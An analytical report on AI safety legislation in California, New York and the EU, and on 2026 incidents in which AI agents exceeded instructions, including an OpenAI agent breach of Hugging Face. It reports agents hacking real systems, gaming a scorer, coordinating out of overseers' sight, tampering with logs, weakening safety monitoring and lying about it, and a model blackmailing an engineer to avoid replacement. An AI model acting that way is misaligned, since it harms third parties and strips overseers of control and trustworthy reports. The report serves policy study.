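In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, and they would have been liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

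Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned that it could create a false sense of security by covering only large, expensive models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he accepted that the state might need to act alone but insisted that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Yet Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that he also agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe.

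Both demands are hard to satisfy if only past harm counts as evidence. In a reply from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom called the risks urgent while urging caution, and said that voluntary promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### The expert report and the new law

Newsom asked three academics to recommend a better approach. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a prominent critic of the vetoed bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their team published in June 2025, argued that policymakers should broaden what they count as evidence to include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. The report noted that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode.

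They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model needed stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. Researchers had caught models deceiving their testers and found that models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. The team called these effects benign so far and noted that experts disagreed about whether or when serious harm might come. They endorsed no bill, but recommended making companies disclose more, protecting employees who report dangers, letting outsiders test models and collecting reports of harm.

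Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Senator Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that it "builds on the work of this report".

The law has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must:

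- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model, and say how far outsiders took part;
- regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Those with lower revenue have lighter duties, however powerful their models.

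The committee's staff listed the evidence behind the bill, most of which came from experiments. During a test, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that the worker would agree. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair when it learned that he was about to replace it. In a video game, a program trained to score points drove a burning boat in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. The staff compared this program to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a comparison Wiener had made about machines in general in 1960.

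These examples vary in strength. Anthropic's testers wrote the blackmail scenario to leave the model almost no other way to avoid replacement, so it shows that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would in ordinary use. In 2022 researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program, which then generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours. This example supports the law poorly because the program was specialised and far too small for the law to cover.

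Better evidence only partly explains why Newsom accepted the second bill. He had objected that the first covered only large, expensive models, but so does the second. The bills differed more in what companies had to do. Unlike the first, the second does not require a shutdown switch or make developers liable for catastrophes. Before passing it, legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade associations opposed it or asked for changes.

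### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called a complete rewrite. Lawmakers won back some of the bill's strength before she signed it in December.

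The final text, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the New York law largely follows California's but adds rules on incident response and on disclosing who owns a developer. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, so New York can adapt its requirements without passing a new law each time. California has no equivalent office. The final text no longer bans releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

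### How much evidence a rule needs

Others also demanded evidence, as Newsom had. In 2024 several California members of Congress opposed the first bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. Li, Bommasani and 15 others wrote that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard.

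Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. Developers hold much of that evidence and choose what to publish. After Bing's chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a full account of what went wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before its tenth flight ended in disaster. Casper and colleagues added that tobacco and oil companies had used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also wrote that five of the 17 signatories of the article on evidence had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

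The comparison with tobacco is weaker than the rest of their case. By 1965 strong evidence showed that smoking killed people, and the companies were denying it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so people can ask for more evidence without denying any. The point about who holds the evidence is much stronger, and it supports rules under which governments require disclosure and testing first, then decide on stricter limits once they see the results. Bommasani and colleagues recommended much the same in California, although their lead writer and two of their senior colleagues had signed the article that Casper criticised.

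The remaining disagreement is about expensive rules. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, the threshold in California's law. A disclosure rule that costs developers $5 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least half a percentage point. A rule that costs $500 million a year would have to lower it by 50 points. Such a rule is plausibly worthwhile only if the disaster is very likely or would cost far more than $1 billion. Nobody knows these chances, as Narayanan and Kapoor would object, but the calculation still shows why a cheap rule needs less evidence than an expensive one. Even a cheap rule is worthless if companies satisfy it with paperwork that doesn't reduce the risk.

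### Company promises in 2026

Both state laws depend on frameworks that the companies write and can change. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

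The old promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had still let people believe the promise was binding. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, but concluded that an honest policy was better than a promise nobody would keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word and that such commitments were now worth little.

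California's law could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but they can weaken a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document to meet its legal duties, so the state may not have been able to enforce the promise in the first place.

In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

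Slowing AI development became a more practical question over the summer. After a series of incidents with AI agents, including a breach in July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently paused training, and that some in the industry credited the letter. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

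On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

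The delay is evidence that an AI company can pause voluntarily despite competition. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, even under the old policy. But six weeks is a small part of the time it takes to develop a model, and Anthropic chose both the delay's length and the test for ending it. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day, but the company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, so the rise is a poor guide to how investors would react to a longer pause.

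Amodei also asked for laws going well beyond those of California and New York. He proposed compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. He wanted governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This last proposal is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, but it would also bind competitors. He wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Politicians in Washington were still arguing over whether federal law should override the states' AI rules altogether.

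## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2025 and 2026

AI agents at OpenAI carried out the July 2026 breach that led employees of AI companies to ask for a way to slow development. The agents exceeded their instructions, meaning they took significant actions nobody had asked for. Agents often do this because the extra steps seem likely to improve their score on the task.

Misuse is a different failure because a person wants the harm. In Monterrey, Mexico, for example, an attacker used an AI system against a water utility, and the system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. A witness told US senators that the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but refusals help much less when the request is harmless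 and the agent picks a harmful way to carry it out.

### From a boat race to working software

Researchers first saw the problem in much simpler programs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, described a hypothetical cleaning robot that could earn its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own camera. The paper called this reward hacking. That December OpenAI published a real example, the burning boat that California's legislative staff cited nine years later. The program's designers had rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, which they took as a fair measure of racing. It scored about 20% more than human players on average by circling in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing.

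In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when told to make a piece of code run faster, had instead found the answer the scoring program had already computed and submitted it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no each time. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, although he had told it to change nothing. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin was not running a test with a score to maximise, so the deletion was not reward hacking in the narrow sense.

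### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work so that it could measure the agents' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet. Two models took part in the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and the other, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage.

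OpenAI had several warnings before the breach, and most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raises an alert about the agents' activity. Staff on call decide that the test can continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.
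- **4–5 July:** heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service. Security staff later rebuild it, which happens to erase the agents' message board. The people in charge do not know that the board exists, and the tests resume.
- **8 July:** agents set up a new message board.
- **11–12 July:** over a weekend, agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.
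- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, announces that an autonomous agent attacked it. It does not know whose.
- **19 July:** an alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, which have by now broken into some of OpenAI's own systems as well.
- **20–21 July:** OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and makes its part public.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems. Hugging Face's defenders first turned to a leading American model for help, but its safeguards against hacking hindered them, so they used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

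The best-known figures for the scale come from Senate testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, who said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. METR's written report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), puts the number launched, across several models, in the tens of thousands, so the share that joined the attack was 7% or less. The report is the main outside check on OpenAI's account. The three investigators spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details.

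They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the test's scorer. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the work. But some had read a published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got the text. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have helped them. OpenAI (2026) had first reported, in July, that the agents went to Hugging Face to steal the answers.

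The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of how they came to join the attack. Many recognised that attacking a real company was outside their task. One held back for this reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

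OpenAI's staff could stop the agents, but from 8 to 19 July they did not know that anything was wrong. They began stopping the agents once they understood what was happening. Wiener had warned in 1960 that an off switch is no use to an operator who is unaware of a problem.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

An OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is more troubling than the damage, because a victim that does not notice a breach depends on the developer to find and report it. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its own intruder within days.

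By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

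In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The number is hard to interpret because it depends on what companies look for and choose to disclose, and nobody has published how many agent runs went well.

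### A warning shot or a badly run test

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, used the same phrase in the Senate and added that next time "we may not be so lucky." One of the three outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning people get. They all take the breach as evidence of a general tendency in these models that would do more damage as the models improve.

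Others blamed the way OpenAI had set up the test. In its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen traced the incident to OpenAI's decisions about how to develop and test the system. Much of the evidence supports this. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, reduced their safeguards and set them some tasks that they could not do. It had also not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere to these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure could also fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software used in ordinary ChatGPT. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins was suspicious of the whole disclosure. In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he described it to Straight Arrow News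 as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second."

The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and the outside investigators did not examine the safeguards. Even if the figure is right, many agents could still join an attack. If 7% join without safeguards and 0.07% join with them, a company that runs a million agents in the same situation would still have 700 attackers.

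A bad setup is also a weaker explanation for why the agents tried than for how they got so far. Nobody had told them to cheat or to attack a real company. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which makes a model more likely to repeat them. The cases at Anthropic and Meta are further evidence that the fault was not limited to one company's settings, although they also happened in tests.

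The evidence is weaker for the most alarming interpretation, that the agents were plotting against people. Painter testified that they spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. This difference matters for judging the agents' motives, but it is only slightly reassuring, because people investigate such incidents by reading the same records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries that investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice, but a more capable agent's attempts may be harder to detect.

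A fault in training and a careless test can both be to blame, just as a software bug and a missing interlock were both to blame for the Therac-25 overdoses. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for assigning blame. If the setup was the whole problem, better isolation and monitoring should solve it, and OpenAI has introduced much of both. For example, when a severe alert comes in, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Such a rule might have ended the test on 27 June. Researchers cited in Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They have the better argument, since OpenAI had tested the environment its agents escaped from and believed it was secure.

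### What governments proposed and what took effect

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | None yet; in committee in late November |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI; other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents | The subpoena is a binding demand for information |
| 8 September | California's governor signs two of four AI bills that OpenAI supports | New law |
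| 9 September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national rules | None |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | An inquiry, not a rule |
| 29 September | A legal group sues OpenAI over the breach | None unless the court grants an order |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | None |
| October | US agencies publish practices for incidents with agents | Voluntary |
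| Mid-October | The European Commission reveals that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | Requests under the EU AI Act |
| Early December | The Commission considers formal investigations | None opened by 6 December |

The only new binding rules in the table are the two California laws, and the breach probably did not inspire them. The four bills dealt with independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. California's legislators normally introduce bills by February, so the breach can at most have helped these two pass.

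Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they cited the breach as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to do so. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The sponsors had therefore already settled on the idea, and the breach gave them a better argument for it.

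They also wrote that the bill "addresses the problems" the breach had caused, but its text does not support this claim. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast noted in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that the breach began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. Developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, so an exemption for testing makes sense if tests stay contained. Congress could keep the exemption but end it once an agent reaches someone else's computers.

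Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January, when he joins the Democratic leadership in the House. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and John Kennedy planned a kill switch bill of his own. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's AI bills had a date for a vote in mid-September. The White House announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but did not publish it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

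OpenAI's request to Congress was more detailed than most of these. The company asked for common tests, independent assessment, compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, cautioned that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Still, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach months earlier under a duty of prompt notice, if that duty covered the victims as well as the regulator. OpenAI also wanted compulsory evaluations before release, but these would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model.

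At the September hearing, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declined to attend, Hawley argued for liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that existing law might not achieve that, because criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent and no person at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. He suggested that Congress consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. His proposal would not cover the Hugging Face breach, which caused none of these.

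Some cases are proceeding under older laws. Alabama's attorney general is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated consumer protection law, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. The legal group LASST has asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit".

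Several senators worried that stricter rules would let China take the lead. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked. His point about control inside China is fair, but Chinese companies might still train more powerful models while American ones waited.

The European Commission could act sooner than Congress, because its AI Office already has powers under the AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests about the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc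 (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it could open investigations this month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that put a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with the research model. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling, but the outside investigators estimated that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

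## How AI incidents are defined, recorded and reported

Governments know about many of the AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 only because the developers told them. The founder of the best-known AI incident database modeled it on civil aviation's much older system for learning from mistakes, but he could not copy the part that persuades pilots to report their own mistakes.

### Why aviation collects near misses

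On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken their clearance for the approach as permission to descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to the pilots at TWA.

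After the crash the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confide in the body that could suspend their licences. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
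2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. They remove the names and other identifying details.
4. They warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and add the anonymous account to a public database.
5. The FAA does not use the report to punish the reporter. If it learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty, provided that the reporter filed within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has no other recent violation. Crimes and accidents get no protection.

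Near misses are worth recording because they are far more common than crashes, they show which safeguards worked, and the crew survive to explain what they were thinking. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it warns that they cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. Sean McGregor, a computer scientist, credited such shared records with much of the improvement in airline safety. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how he built the AI Incident Database on the same idea, so that engineers and product managers could learn from one another's failures.

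### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database records alleged harms and "near harm" events in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. Most submitters have sent only one report, but a handful have sent hundreds. The most prolific are current or former editors. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, documented in 4,743 reports.

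McGregor's database has no investigators, and few companies share information with it. Since 2023 its editors have recorded developers' own accounts of what went wrong, but Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of new incidents. Records of the rest depend on journalists, who can seldom supply enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same fault. The Uber crash in Tempe is an exception. A researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from public reports about it, but only because official investigators had already examined the crash in detail.

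*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares two other collections, which use different definitions. The AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) repository also takes submissions from the public, which editors review. It accepts potential harm, but the event must be public and amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The OECD's monitor finds cases by scanning reputable news media. It counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of people's rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classifies events with only potential harm as hazards.

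All three can therefore record a near miss only if it becomes news, and most never do. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses that involve AI.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that takes its count from the AI Incident Database, reportedly shows 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Harm may not have risen by the same 55%, because an event enters the database only if somebody notices that AI was involved, a journalist writes about it and someone submits the article. If AI harmed people on 2,000 occasions in each of two years, and the database captured 12% of them in the first year and 18% in the second, the count would rise from 240 to 360 with no change in harm. The count would also rise if more people used AI, even if every system became somewhat safer.

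The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. A database can count all of Robodebt's false debts as one entry, the same as a single bad answer from a chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with whether a recurring fault should count once or many times. The databases are much better for finding examples and noticing new kinds of failure than for measuring trends.

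### What developers must report

Developers have records that journalists lack, and lawmakers have begun to require developers to report incidents. These requirements differ in what triggers them and in what happens to a company that doesn't report.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Depends largely on national law |
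| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms; the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
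| Federal practices of October 2026 | An agent's significant uninstructed action that breaches its operator's controls; near misses | None binding | NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | None |

According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2026. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for those systems, the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies, and only the Commission can enforce it.

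In California, every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but only the large ones can be fined for failing to do so. Members of the public can also report incidents. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but officials must produce an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

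New York's law, which takes effect the same day, uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have tied the reporting duty to much greater harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. Better monitoring software would help only partly. In one study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

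The federal practices are broader because they concern what an agent did, whether or not anyone was hurt. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies do not count actions as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into taking them with planted instructions. They define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

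A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company, but the NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A developer who read only the release might not report cases where an agent broke its restrictions but stayed inside the company's network. Such cases are the closest equivalent to the United crew's escape, because the company can study them before the same fault hurts someone.

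The ten practices range from preparation to public disclosure. The agencies advise developers to restrict agents to a list of approved network addresses where possible, rehearse their response to incidents and build a way to stop agents quickly. They also advise giving outsiders a way to report problems, which could catch some that automated monitors miss. NIST plans further work on collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents.

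### Twenty visa applications

In 2026 Anthropic gave a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model filed 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and found no intrusion into its systems. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

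| Definition | Does the case count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably | A "near harm" is enough, and the case is public |
| AIAAIC | Doubtful | Potential harm is enough, but 20 unprocessed forms are hardly a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| OECD incident | No | Nobody suffered a listed harm; it could count as a hazard |
| EU serious incident | No | Nobody suffered a listed harm |
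| California and New York critical safety incident | No | Nobody died or was injured, and the model is not known to have deceived Anthropic |
| Federal control incident | Probably | The model left its task without instructions to do so |

Most of the legal definitions exclude the case because they require harm. California's clause on deception comes closest because it requires no injury. White House officials called the model's use of government systems "fraudulent", but the clause only covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The false application was made to the State Department, not the developer, and did not materially increase that risk.

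The federal definition fits much better, though "significant" is open to interpretation. Twenty incomplete forms did little damage, but a model that substitutes a live government website for a broken test page might do the same with a bank's payment page. The case would have been a near miss if a network filter had blocked the model's attempt to reach the real form. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that Anthropic had since revised its evaluation process.

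Anthropic also disclosed that in July one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. If officers had arrested an innocent person because of it, the OECD could count the arrest as a violation of human rights, but California would not require a report unless someone was injured or killed, or the model had also deceived Anthropic in the way the law describes. The state's lawmakers wanted early notice of catastrophes, and a narrow reporting requirement spares the emergency office from sorting through thousands of minor faults, but it also means the office will see few of the small failures that might precede a large one.

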